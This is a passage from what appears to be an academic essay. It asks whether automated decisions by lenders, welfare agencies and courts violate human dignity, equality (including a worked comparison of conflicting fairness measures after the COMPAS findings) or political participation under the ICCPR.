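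Under that second answer, the ten-minute immigration appeal is as unfair as the automated one, so its supporters would have to demand far more from human officials than most legal systems now do. They would also have to explain why a person's understanding matters so much even when it doesn't change the result. Tasioulas argues that the state owes reasons to the people it acts against, and that only someone who can commit to those reasons can really give them. If he is right, Article 14 already contains a right to a human decision wherever it applies. But if being heard means only that the argument can change the result, Article 14 entitles Taylor to a process that responds to what she knows, whether or not a person runs it.

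## Whether being judged by a machine violates dignity

Suppose the software assessing OQ had read every letter she sent, answered each of her points and reached a decision nobody could fault. She might still feel that a machine should not be judging her. People who share this reaction often say that such decisions violate human dignity, but they can mean different things by it.

People who say that an automated loan decision violates the applicant's dignity can mean different things. Some mean that the lender treats her as an object, or as a set of data, when it hands her case to software. A human clerk could in principle wrong her in the same way, because this complaint is about how the lender treats her. Others mean that software cannot feel empathy for her or show her mercy. Still others find it humiliating to submit to a machine's authority, even if the machine decides well. Someone can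 accept any one of these complaints and reject the others.

Huq tries not to rely on the word "dignity", which he thinks is useful only once a fuller theory has given it content. He cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses, including equality, liberty and the status of institutions. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) point out that regulators need fairly concrete criteria to decide which systems are too risky, and they list human dignity among the values too ambiguous to supply them. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), offer theories that could give the word more content.

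### Treating a person as an object

Kant's formula of humanity requires us to treat the humanity in every person "never simply as a means" but always also as an end. The word "simply" matters because people use one another all the time. A borrower uses a bank to buy a car, and the bank uses her to earn interest. On Kant's view, this is fine as long as each respects the other as someone who has her own purposes and can reason about them. The bank would violate the formula if it lied about the terms, because the borrower could then not decide for herself whether to accept them.

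Ulgen's *AI and the Crisis of the Self* applies this idea to automated decisions. When the pandemic prevented students in the UK and elsewhere in Europe from sitting their exams in 2020, algorithms set their grades from past results and averages. Ulgen thinks this reduced the students to "mere statistics". The Norwegian data protection authority also objected to one of these systems, run by the International Baccalaureate Organisation, but on the grounds that it did not grade students fairly, accurately and transparently. A student whose grade was right could still complain that she never had the chance to earn it. That seems a fair complaint about dignity, but a committee of teachers working from the same averages would also have denied her that chance.

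Solove and Matsumi make a slightly different complaint about data, arguing that software strips away whatever it cannot process. They quote an earlier book of Solove's, which says databases record "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". A credit file might show that a woman missed three payments but not that she missed them while nursing her dying father. The omission could lead the lender to refuse her a loan, but it isn't obviously an insult, since a human clerk with the same file would know no more. If the problem is the missing detail, the lender can ask for her reasons, and newer software could process them.

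### The hijacked airliner and the refused loan

The rule against treating people as objects is central to German constitutional law. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, famously applied it in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) on hijacked airliners.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its air force shoot down an airliner if hijackers meant to use it to kill people. Germany's constitutional court struck the law down, partly because the federal parliament had no power to pass it and partly because it violated the right to life together with the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The court said that dignity generally forbids the state to turn a person into a "mere object" by disregarding her standing as a conscious subject with rights. It reasoned that the passengers and crew could do nothing to avert the attack, and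 that the state would be killing them as a means of saving people on the ground, which was wrong even if they would probably die anyway. The court also rejected as a fiction the idea that passengers consent to this risk when they board.

They reached the opposite conclusion about the hijackers. If only hijackers are on board, shooting down the plane does not violate their dignity, because the state is holding them responsible for a course they chose and could still abandon. Making someone answer for her own conduct respects her as a subject, even if she dies as a result.

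OQ's position was very different from the passengers'. The lender refused to lend to her but left her other rights intact, and it didn't use her to rescue anyone. It was also a private company, although Germany's constitution requires the state to protect people's dignity from others as well as to respect it. She resembles the passengers mainly in how little influence she had, since she could not find out what would improve her score.

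The judgment also does not support the idea that a human must decide. Under the law, the defence minister or a deputy would have given the order to shoot, and the state would still have treated the passengers as objects. The Bundesverfassungsgericht also said that whether the state treats someone as an object depends on the specific situation, so its reasoning cannot show that all automated decisions violate dignity.

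Some judgments by machines might violate dignity. Suppose a welfare agency stops a disabled man's payments because software predicts that he could work. The agency doesn't tell him why and accepts no reply. He depends on the money and cannot influence the decision, and the agency is sacrificing him to save money for others. But the agency could give him influence by explaining the prediction and letting him answer it, whether or not a human considered his answer.

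A defender of human decisions might object that software has no attitude towards anyone, so it can never regard a person as a subject. That may be true, but traffic lights have no attitudes either, and nobody thinks a red light degrades the driver. The engineers who install the light can still have proper regard for drivers. The defender could answer that traffic lights don't assess anyone's character or prospects, but she will then need one of the other complaints to explain why assessment is different.

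### Dignity as equal high rank

Waldron doubts that Kant's best-known definition captures what dignity means in law. Kant's German word, *Würde*, is closer to "worth", and people naturally respond to something of great worth by protecting or treasuring it. Dignity used to go with rank. A king had one kind and a bishop another, and other people owed them respect and deference. Waldron thinks modern law has kept the high rank and given it to everybody. *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, a review of the book version in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his remark that people's standard status is now "more like an earldom than like the status of a peasant". He calls the airliner ruling admirable and thinks it may be right, but he believes it uses the word in a sense far from this one.

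Several features of law fit Waldron's account of dignity. Hate speech laws protect ordinary people's standing, somewhat as older laws protected noblemen from insults. Courts hold hearings because people have their own point of view on what they did. The law also relies on people to apply most of its rules to themselves, as a driver does when she sees a speed limit and slows down. Waldron contrasts this with herding cows with a cattle prod.

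This reliance on people's self-control gives OQ a better complaint than the airliner ruling does. Waldron quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that judging people by unpublished laws affronted their dignity by showing indifference to their ability to govern themselves. SCHUFA's scoring method is not a law, but it can affect people in a similar way, because someone who doesn't know what counts against her can't adjust her conduct. That is a serious objection to secret scoring, but it would apply equally to a bank manager with secret criteria, and SCHUFA could meet it by publishing its method.

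High rank might also support a claim to a human judge. Until 1948, a British peer charged with a serious crime went before other peers instead of an ordinary jury. If everyone now has something like a peer's rank, perhaps everyone can insist on judgment by an equal, which software is not. But software is not a superior or an inferior either. A nobleman might resent a commoner's judgment because it reversed their ranks, whereas a scoring program is only the bank's instrument and has no rank.

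Huq doubts that Waldron's account has much bearing on algorithms, since it is mainly a rejection of certain kinds of social ranking. The account might have more bearing if human attention became a privilege. Suppose a bank gave wealthy customers a personal manager and left everyone else to software. That would look like the old hierarchy, and South Africa's Constitutional Court, which Waldron cites, has said that the country's constitution does not allow distinctions that treat people as "second class citizens". But the bank could remove the distinction by using the software for wealthy customers too.

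### Empathy, blame and mercy

Solove and Matsumi think decisions about people require moral and emotional abilities that machines lack. They draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions contain a kind of intelligence because they make us aware of what is valuable. A judge who feels pity when a defendant describes her childhood may be noticing something that ought to affect the sentence. They also give the example of university admissions. A good committee wants to be consistent, but it also wants a balanced class and will make an exception for an applicant with unusual experience. It has to weigh these aims against one another without a formula, which Solove and Matsumi thought in 2024 machines could not do.

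Ulgen makes a similar claim using Kant's distinction between determinant and reflective judgment. Someone making a determinant judgment already has the rule and only has to see that the case falls under it, while someone making a reflective judgment starts with the case and has to find the rule. An automated system might reject an application for a health test because the form is incomplete, but a person could consider whether the missing answer matters.

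These examples quickly became dated, because language models can now attempt both tasks. Researchers can test how well the models do, but not whether the applicant has lost something because the model feels nothing for her, assuming that it does feel nothing.

It is hard to see why a defendant would be entitled to anyone's feelings. Judges are supposed to set their personal sympathies aside, and no one can get a new trial on the ground that the judge felt nothing. People also sympathise more readily with some defendants than with others. In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran studied, the federal judges had less sympathy for the unrepentant defendant than for the remorseful one, though the two had equal dignity.

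A better argument for human judges concerns blame. Solove and Matsumi cite the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, who argues that risk scores are part of a longer effort to move judges away from moral judgment of individual defendants and towards statistics about populations. The airliner ruling suggests why this matters. If making a person answer for her choices respects her as a subject, a court that sentences her only for what she is likely to do next withholds that respect. A human judge who simply follows the score withholds it too. But people also express blame to one another, and a community uses a sentence to condemn what an offender did. Software can produce the words, but it is less clear that it can condemn anyone, because it doesn't belong to the community whose rules she broke.

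Someone could reply that the community condemns the offender through its laws, whoever or whatever applies them. If that reply fails, there is a reason to keep human judges for criminal sentences. That reason doesn't apply to credit decisions, because a lender is not supposed to condemn anyone.

Mercy is a separate matter, because it means sparing someone a consequence that she may fully deserve. Huq considers it a poor foundation for a right, since nobody is entitled to it and it has become rare even in criminal justice. But people can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it. Article 6 of the ICCPR, for example, gives anyone under a death sentence the right to seek a pardon or a lighter sentence. That right would be worthless if the request went to a person or machine with no power to grant it. However, the covenant contains no similar right for lesser punishments,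 let alone for decisions about benefits or loans. An institution could also instruct its software to make allowances for hardship. Some might call this another rule rather than mercy, but the distinction might not matter to a debtor who benefited.

### When the machine performs better

Even a sound complaint about dignity would have to be weighed against the benefits of automation. Le Moli (2022) argues in *AI vs Human Dignity*, an essay in the Revue Européenne du Droit, that dignity can require a human to act even where a machine would do the job better. Le Moli contrasts consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, with deontologists, who think that some duties hold whatever the results. International law treats dignity as a source of other rights. Le Moli concludes that dignity favours the deontologists' view, so better performance is not enough to justify handing a decision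 to AI.

The airliner ruling shows that dignity can work in this way, since the judges would not let the state kill the passengers even to save people on the ground. Le Moli's own examples include cameras in changing rooms and the publication of people's private debts, both of which data protection authorities have treated as threats to dignity. A camera in a changing room is wrong even if it is an excellent way to catch thieves, so dignity can override efficiency. But a right to a human decision also needs an argument that replacing a human with a machine offends dignity, and the camera example does not provide one, because a guard watching through a peephole would be at least as degrading.

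Other human rights may favour a decision by a machine. Shany mentions patients who want an AI-assisted diagnosis and people with disabilities, who could demand AI systems under their right to support for living in the community. A hospital that insisted on less accurate human diagnoses would have to justify this to a patient whose cancer it missed, because her dignity matters too. Letting patients opt out of AI diagnosis avoids much of this conflict, but it works less well when a patient's choice puts others at risk, such as when she has an infectious disease that a doctor is more likely to miss than the AI.

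### Submitting to a machine

Kant thought people's dignity should also show in how they behave towards others. He told his readers not to be anyone's lackey, and he considered bowing and scraping before another person unworthy of a human being. Waldron finds a similar idea in ordinary usage, in which a person with dignity is upright and self-possessed and does not become abject when things go badly. If grovelling to a person is undignified, grovelling to a machine might seem even worse.

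Kant's objection to servility resembles Shany's worry that machines with power over people's fates appear to rank above them. But people can accept a decision without being servile. A job applicant who smiles through a forty-minute video interview because she has heard that the scoring software rewards it loses some of the self-possession that Waldron describes. She has a real complaint, but so does an applicant who has to flatter a vain manager.

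Huq thinks that a decision by machine may even be better for a person's dignity. Welfare offices and criminal courts process people in large numbers, and it can be humiliating to have an official judge you in a few minutes. A claimant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may be prejudiced or simply dislike her, and other people may find out. A machine is impersonal and does not judge her in that sense. Waldron's account of dignified bearing gives this some support, because a claimant may keep her composure more easily when filling in a form at home than when explaining her debts to an official.

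Submission is a more serious problem for people who cannot leave. Waldron considers the view that the legal ban on degrading treatment targets gross humiliation in places such as prisons and hospitals, where others control almost every part of a person's life. A prisoner whom software keeps in his cell, and who can't get anyone to discuss it with him, is far more vulnerable than someone refused a loan. He may need human contact as much as a human decision, and a prison could provide either one without the other.

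### How people feel and how others treat them

Huq bases his suggestion that people may feel less judged by a machine on what he calls plausible assumptions, not on a study. Interviews that Reuben Binns and colleagues published in 2018 suggest the opposite. Their paper's title includes the complaint that a decision was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Huq quotes their finding that the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data could seem unfair. Both complaints are partly about statistics, so people might also have made them about a human loan officer who relied on the same percentage.

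Huq also cites a report of public concern that risk scores for child abuse ignore people's efforts to turn their lives around. This concern is close to what the German judges meant by respecting someone as a subject, because a parent who has changed wants others to recognise that she did it herself. A score that gave more weight to recent conduct would reflect the change but might not give her that recognition.

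Later research suggests that respect is not always people's main concern. In the robot court experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia and the 2025 study by Yurrita and colleagues, people were largely concerned with practical matters such as accuracy and support, which an institution could address while still automating decisions.

The psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice suggests that human officials may have an advantage over machines. Huq quotes Tyler and Huo's conclusion that people defer more readily to officials who seem to act fairly and from trustworthy motives. Software may have no motives to trust, although the people who run it do. Huq adds that other researchers have challenged the evidence for this effect.

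These findings would not settle the matter if violating a person's dignity depends on how others treat her rather than how she feels. Feelings cannot be all that counts, because hospital staff who mock an unconscious man violate his dignity although he feels nothing. Nor does a nobleman suffer a violation just because he feels degraded by having to queue with his tenants. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court likewise held that everyone has dignity regardless of their mental state, and that others can violate only a person's claim to respect.

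If dignity depends on how people are treated rather than how they feel, a defender of human decisions has to explain how an institution wrongs someone who doesn't mind being judged by a machine. Feelings still matter somewhat, because the meaning of many acts depends on custom. Spitting at someone is an insult because people understand it as one. If most people in a country understood automated refusals as a sign of contempt, an agency that knew this and sent them anyway would be showing contempt, at least until habits changed.

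If feelings count in their own right, a claimant who dreads being judged by an official has as good a case as one who dreads being judged by a computer. Lawmakers would then have no reason to ban either kind of decision. They could let each claimant choose, as Shany's opt-out does for people who want a human, but they would also have to offer a machine to people who don't want a stranger looking into their lives.

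## Whether equality favours human decisions

Article 26 of the ICCPR makes everyone equal before the law. It requires states to prohibit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion, social origin and property, and to protect people against it effectively. Complaints about discrimination are easier to test than complaints about dignity, because researchers can compare how different groups fare. Shany warns that governments could seriously harm the right to non-discrimination by using AI systems to profile people. If software discriminates more than humans do, people have a reason to demand a human decision.

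### How software comes to discriminate

Some systems single out a group directly. Maroussia Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* gives the example of a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud that targeted non-citizens. Bias can also come from the records that software learns from. Police find more crime in places they patrol heavily. A program that learns from their records sends more officers to the same places, where they find more crime, which seems to confirm its predictions.

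Removing race or sex from the data may not stop a program from favouring one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a program that predicts who will make a good computer programmer and is given no data on anyone's sex. It learns that people who studied mathematics do well. Because society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, the program favours men anyway. Some philosophers say that being likely to study mathematics is part of what being male means socially, so the program did have information about sex. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, calls removing such data, or "fairness through unawareness", the dominant approach and criticises its limitations.

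It can be hard to say when a stand-in of this kind is unfair. The retailer Staples used software that varied its online prices by area according to the location of a competitor's shops. The software did not respond to customers' wealth, but the areas with lower prices were richer on average, so poorer customers tended to pay more. Many legal systems treat a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it harms a protected group and nobody can justify it. If requiring a mathematics degree harmed such a group, an employer would have to show that the job needs one, whether a program or a manager applied the rule.

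### Whether a human would discriminate less

Human decision-makers grew up in the society that produced the records. They can also see or guess a person's race and sex, which engineers can at least leave out of the data.

Some evidence suggests that human discretion can worsen racial disparities. A 2019 study by Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that when recommendations based on risk scores advised against cash bail, American judges were more likely to demand it anyway if the defendant was Black. Some studies also found that racial disparities in federal sentences grew after *United States v. Booker* gave judges more discretion. In child welfare, Lévesque cites a finding that American agencies investigate 53 percent of Black families, 32 percent of Hispanic families and 28 percent of white families. Differences in poverty might explain part of that gap, but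 worries about prejudice were one reason agencies turned to software. The software didn't always work as they hoped, and Lévesque also cites research on child welfare workers who reduced the racial disparities in an algorithm's decisions.

Virginia Eubanks, who has studied automated welfare systems, fears that bias against women and minorities becomes more likely when nobody involved feels empathy. Huq agrees that prejudice is sometimes a failure of empathy. But he sees no reason to expect officials to suddenly become fairer, and thinks that giving them more discretion would also let the prejudiced ones act on their prejudice more freely. One advantage of software is that engineers can correct a bias once for everyone, though this helps only if somebody finds the bias and wants to correct it.

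Central control can also spread a mistake. Suppose a lender's software learned to refuse anyone called Jamila because several past borrowers with that name had defaulted. Creel and Hellman, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, think such an arbitrary rule is not a moral problem in itself but becomes one if every lender uses the same software, or different products trained on the same data, because then no Jamila can borrow anywhere. Human loan officers would make this less likely, since they would probably not share such an odd mistake, but so would systems trained on different data.

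### Two measures of fairness that conflict

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk tool used in sentencing Eric Loomis. COMPAS does not use information about race. But ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly marked Black people as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white people. In the tool's defence, it was also true that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

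Suppose a lender scores 100 people in each of two groups and refuses anyone the software flags as likely to default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Reliable people wrongly flagged | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| Flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

A reliable person in Group A is four times as likely to lose her loan as a reliable person in Group B. The lender can still say that it treats the groups equally, because it catches the same share of defaulters in each and its flags are equally likely to be correct in both.

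The numbers have to come out this way because of how they are related:

share of reliable people wrongly flagged = share of defaulters flagged × (defaulters ÷ reliable people) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags)

For Group A, this is 0.8 × 50/50 × 10/40, or 20 percent. For Group B, it is 0.8 × 20/80 × 4/16, or 5 percent. Only the middle term differs in value, and it describes the groups, not the software. If groups default at different rates, a lender that keeps the other two terms equal will wrongly flag a larger share of the reliable people in one group, unless it makes no wrong flags at all. Computer scientists published general proofs of this conflict soon after the ProPublica article.

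The lender could equalise the rates of wrong flags, but its flagging would become less accurate. Lowering Group A's rate to 5 percent while keeping 80 percent of its flags correct would mean catching only 10 of the group's 50 defaulters. Alternatively, the lender could raise Group B's rate to 20 percent by flagging 12 more reliable people there. Only half of Group B's flags would then be correct, and nobody in Group A would benefit.

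The formula applies whether a person or a machine does the flagging. A loan officer who caught 80 percent of defaulters and was right about 80 percent of the people she flagged would also turn away 10 reliable people in Group A and 4 in Group B. If both her figures were 60 percent, she would wrongly turn away 40 percent of reliable people in Group A and 10 percent in Group B, twice the gap at 80 percent. If both were 90 percent, the rates would be 10 and 2.5 percent, half the gap at 80 percent. Huq likewise says that human decisions can distribute errors just as unequally while producing more of them. He concludes that lawmakers should treat discrimination separately from any right to a human decision.

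Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people should not hold software to a stricter standard of fairness than loan officers. He imagines a job market where past sexism has left more men than women qualified for certain jobs. An employer's judgment that an applicant is qualified may then be more reliable for men than for women. Many people would not think that fairness requires the employer to adjust its hiring until the judgment is equally reliable for both. If they are right, it is hard to see why fairness would require a risk score to mean the same thing for every group. He is confident that the same standards should apply in both settings but less sure which standard is right, and he allows that neither measure may define fairness.

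Other measures give different answers. Babic and Johnson King, for instance, calculate the ratio of the two kinds of mistake within each group, and treat a difference between the groups' ratios as a sign that the decision-maker cares more about one group than the other. The lender in the example passes their test because the ratio is the same in both groups. It wrongly flags 10 people and misses 10 defaulters in Group A, and makes 4 mistakes of each kind in Group B.

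The choice of measure also depends on what happens to the people the software flags. Being wrongly flagged is bad for someone who loses a loan, but might be good for someone who gets free debt advice. The quality of the records matters too, and so do the causes of the different default rates, since Group A may be poorer because of past discrimination. People have to settle these questions, but they can do so only for the system as a whole. Oversight of the whole system could reveal that reliable people in Group A lose their loans four times as often. An official who reviews one refusal at a time cannot see this, so a right to have her look at the file would do little about it.

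### The claim to be treated as an individual

A reliable woman in Group A might instead complain that the lender judged her by what other people had done. Many people would say the lender failed to treat her as an individual.

In 2011 Lippert-Rasmussen argued that you treat someone as an individual if, and only if, you take into account all the relevant information about her that is reasonably available to you. Munch and Knudsen discuss this account in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. The information can be statistical. On this account, a lender may use default rates as long as it doesn't ignore the applicant's own record, and software could meet the standard more easily than a busy clerk.

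In Munch and Knudsen's main example of a failure, a human makes the decision. Parker, the head of admissions at a college, rejects Muhammad's application after a brief look because Muhammad's name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Parker has better evidence in front of him but doesn't use it.

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's account turns a particular wrong into a general duty to be careful with evidence. If Parker had misread Muhammad's exam results, he would also have ignored available information, but Muhammad would hardly complain that Parker had denied his individuality. Eidelson thinks the wrong lies in disregarding someone's autonomy, here by ignoring that how Muhammad behaves is up to him. Munch and Knudsen reply that wrongfully locking a man up also disregards his autonomy without obviously disregarding his individuality.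 In their view, treating people as individuals means taking notice of what they believe, want and intend, and judging them by their race or sex alone fails to do this.

Some scoring systems would be unacceptable on these accounts. A lender can learn something about OQ's choices from her past payments, but much less from her neighbours' payments. Lévesque points out that COMPAS's questionnaire includes a question about being raised by a single parent, which nobody chooses. But a judge who reads about a defendant's childhood in a report may draw the same conclusion from it. Huq adds that a ban on using unchosen traits would rule out many ordinary ways of treating people, and that it is hard to separate what people choose from what they don't.

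People generalise all the time and could hardly make decisions otherwise. An experienced loan officer who distrusts applicants with gaps in their employment is relying on past borrowers, as software does, but on fewer of them and with a less reliable memory. Sometimes equality requires ignoring individual differences. Airports screen everyone's bags although passengers are not equally dangerous, and many people would think it less fair to search only those who seem risky. If a generalisation does not fit someone, the right to be an exception offers a more direct remedy than a human decision-maker, who may make the same generalisation.

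Huq thinks the complaint has more force when the state blames someone for a past act than when it predicts a future one. Governments rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and he sees no obvious reason not to use such evidence to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. To show why blame might be different, he imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees the screen believes it is blue. The laptop's owner, who is elsewhere, believes the same because of the odds. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

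Suppose nine out of ten tenants in a building hid income from a welfare agency, and the agency fines one tenant for fraud on that evidence alone. It would have fined her whether or not she had been honest, so its fines give the tenants no reason to be honest. Courts have long been wary of such evidence. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court held that "mathematical chances" were not enough to make a bus company liable for an accident.

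Huq doubts that this supports a general right to a human decision. He says deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. He also points out that software can use evidence about a particular person, that human officials can rely on statistics, and that most government uses of machine learning involve prediction. His point about deterrence is not fully convincing, because an honest tenant who has to pay for her neighbours' fraud has her own complaint. Governments also use automated systems to assign blame, as Michigan did when policing unemployment benefits. But the tenant needs a rule against punishing people on statistics alone, because a human official who fined her on the same figures would wrong her just as much.

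### Judges who could be judged

Equality can also concern the relationship between the person judging and the person judged. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) developed role-reversibility, the idea Pasquale borrows that judges should themselves be liable to be judged. They accept that people can catch some disastrous errors that machines miss, but expect this argument for human judges to "wear thin" as the technology improves.

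Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own argument starts from democratic equality, the idea that citizens govern themselves as equals. A juror can think that she might have been in the defendant's place. The verdict then comes from an equal, and the community can regard it as part of governing itself. They don't claim that people invented juries for this reason, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is one of the best reasons to keep it. They add that courts will be ready for robot jurors when they have robot defendants. They therefore object to judges who could never face the kind of judgment they give, rather than to machines as such.

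In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility also makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. This can both help and harm equality. A juror may easily imagine being a driver who looked at her phone for a moment and hit a cyclist, but find it much harder to imagine being homeless and stealing to pay for drugs. If mercy depends on picturing yourself in the defendant's place, it will go more often to people who resemble the jurors. Drawing juries from the whole population reduces this problem, but that remedy isn't available when a single judge decides.

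A critic might also say that role-reversibility matters only for its effects, such as making judges careful and restrained. If AI judges could secure those benefits, a legal system would no longer need judges who could trade places with defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would reject this, because they think the relationship between equals matters whatever the results. But that relationship might also exist between citizens and the lawmakers who authorise automated decisions. If members of parliament have to use the automated tax system they authorise, they are exposed to its mistakes like everyone else, even though no human decides each case. This would preserve some of the equality that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value, as long as powerful people cannot escape the systems they impose on others.

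### Who gets a person's attention

Lévesque argues that powerful people can often bypass AI and deal with humans instead, and calls this unearned ability "analog privilege". In one example, a child welfare system treats parents' use of publicly funded mental health care as a sign that they may mistreat their children. Richer parents who pay a private therapist for the same condition never appear in its data. On social media, software moderates most people's posts, but Meta's "cross-check" programme gave prominent users extra review by people. Their posts stayed up during that review, which could harm others, for example when a user had shared someone's intimate images without consent.

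Lévesque also quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who thinks companies and governments try out bad technology on people who can't effectively complain, such as prisoners, children and migrants, before moving up the "privilege gradient". If he is right, the people best able to get a system fixed experience it last.

This suggests an argument for a universal right to a human decision. If influential people keep human attention for themselves, it is probably worth having, and access to it should not depend on wealth or fame. A universal right would give the parent on public insurance some of what the richer parent already has. Article 26 lists property among the forbidden grounds of discrimination, so a state that offered human decisions only to the well-off could already be challenged under it.

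Human attention is not always better, however. When airports introduced automated border checks, elite frequent flyers benefited first, while everyone else queued for an officer. In law, Lévesque expects automated services to be worse than a good lawyer but better than nothing, which is what many people have now. In Washington, D.C., 95 percent of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10 percent of tenants. A tenant facing eviction already has a human judge, so she might gain more from decent legal software than from a right to a human decision. The advantage privileged people have is that they can choose whichever suits them, a person or a machine.

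As with the bank that gave only wealthy customers a personal manager, equality alone cannot show that everyone should get human treatment. Lévesque discusses giving it to all, as the EU does to some extent for important decisions, but also considers the opposite remedy, in which a child welfare agency could add private therapy records and stays in luxury rehabilitation clinics to its data to monitor rich and poor parents alike. Lévesque urges great caution about this because it would extend a harmful system to more people. That is a sensible reason to prefer human treatment for all, but it depends on the system's harm, not on equality. Including the rich might at least lead to complaints that the agency could not ignore.

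Huq suggests, as a plausible assumption and not a finding, that better-off people appeal more often. If he is right, people would use the right unequally even if everyone had it. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 richer and 100 poorer applicants. If 60 of the richer applicants appeal but only 20 of the poorer ones do, and reviewers correct half of the mistakes they see, 70 richer and 90 poorer applicants remain wrongly refused. The software treated the two groups equally, but the right made the results unequal even though everyone held it on the same terms. Even so, 10 poorer applicants are better off than they would have been without the right.

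Lawmakers could narrow the gap by paying for advice and representation, as Lévesque recommends for people harmed by AI systems. They could also require a human to review every refusal, so that nobody has to ask. But with a limited number of reviewers, each case would get less time. Suppose an agency refuses 5,000 people a month and has ten reviewers, who each spend 150 hours a month on cases. If only a tenth of the people appeal, each appeal can get three hours of a reviewer's time. If the agency reviews every refusal, each person gets 18 minutes.

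## Whether automated decisions deny people a share in public power

An automated decision can be accurate, unbiased and polite and still leave someone asking who gave a computer program power over her. Shany links this complaint to the right to political participation under Article 25 of the ICCPR. It lets every citizen take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. Citizens may also vote, stand for election and compete for public service jobs on equal terms.

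The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996) defines "public affairs" broadly to include all of public administration. A welfare ministry's decision to let software judge claims is therefore a public affair. Article 25 would not have helped OQ, because a bank's decision to do the same is not a public affair.

The committee also says that citizens can take part by holding office, voting in elections and referendums, joining assemblies that decide local matters, sitting on bodies that the government consults, and pressing their representatives in public debate. It does not list arguing your own benefit claim. Winning an appeal gives a claimant no more say over the agency's rules than she had before. Voters can help remove the minister who wrote those rules, even if they have never claimed a benefit.

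Unlike the covenant's other rights, the rights in Article 25 belong only to citizens. An asylum seeker cannot vote in the country that decides her claim, though she has more at stake in that decision than most voters have in an election. A right to a human decision based only on Article 25 would therefore exclude her.

One part of the committee's reading fits automation better: when citizens act through representatives, those representatives must actually exercise governmental power and answer for it at elections. Suppose a parliament grants a benefit to people who "cannot reasonably work", and a contractor's software ends up determining what that means in a way no minister can inspect or change. Voters could then replace the minister without changing the contractor's definition. That looks like a real complaint under Article 25, but every citizen shares it, and letting one claimant see a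 human reviewer would not resolve it.

### Making the rules and being heard under them

Political participation is easily confused with a hearing because both give a person a say. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, a book chapter, distinguishes two questions about power. The first is whether the state can justify a particular use of power, as when police use force. The second is whether democratic processes give a government grounds to hold power at all. The chapter illustrates the second with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. A claimant who wants a hearing is usually asking the first question.

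Not all of the usual reasons for giving citizens a share in law-making apply to hearings. Hughes (2014), in *Responsive Government and Duties of Conscience*, lists three that philosophers have offered: citizens' participation makes just laws more likely, the law needs their participation to have legitimate authority, and an equal share of political power expresses equal respect. A hearing applies an existing law, so it does little to make the law more just unless many hearings expose the same fault. It also doesn't give the claimant an equal share of power, because the official decides. The argument about legitimate authority is the most likely to apply to both law-making and hearings.

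Crummey, in *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference*, tries to connect fair procedure to a share in public power by criticising a British rule on challenges to official decisions. A 2015 statute normally requires the High Court to refuse a remedy for an unlawful procedure if a lawful one would very probably have led to much the same result. For example, when a council unlawfully approves a shopping centre without consulting residents, the approval will normally stand if consultation would very probably have changed nothing. Crummey objects that this makes correct results the only point of fair procedure. He thinks fair procedures are also a way of treating citizens as responsible agents with a right to take part in creating and enforcing the law.

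Under the same rule, if a ministry unlawfully skipped a human review of an automated decision, a court might have to let the decision stand because a reviewer would very probably have agreed with the software. On Crummey's view, the claimant would still have lost something. But his example supports that view more easily than a benefits case would, because the residents were discussing a place they share, which is close to ordinary politics, while a woman explaining why she missed an appointment at the benefits office is speaking only for herself.

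### Allegiance and the responsible citizen

T. R. S. Allan's *Procedural Fairness and the Duty of Respect* (1998) gives the best reason to think that a hearing is part of self-government. It claims that people's allegiance to the law depends on their taking part in its procedures as responsible equals.

Governments claim people's allegiance, meaning that people ought to comply even when they could get away with disobeying. A gang can frighten a shopkeeper into paying, but he does nothing wrong if he avoids it. On an argument like Allan's, officials can ask for a woman's allegiance only if they treat her as an equal who can judge whether their demand is justified, so they have to give her reasons and consider her answer. An agency that cuts off her benefit without doing so can enforce the decision, but it has given her no reason to accept it as binding.

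This would explain why a hearing can matter even when the claimant is bound to lose. Huq concedes that his examples from current law may not answer the argument, but he doubts that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations. His doubt has some basis, since most taxpayers never attend a hearing and still think they should pay. A defender of Allan can reply that people need a hearing only when officials act against them in particular.

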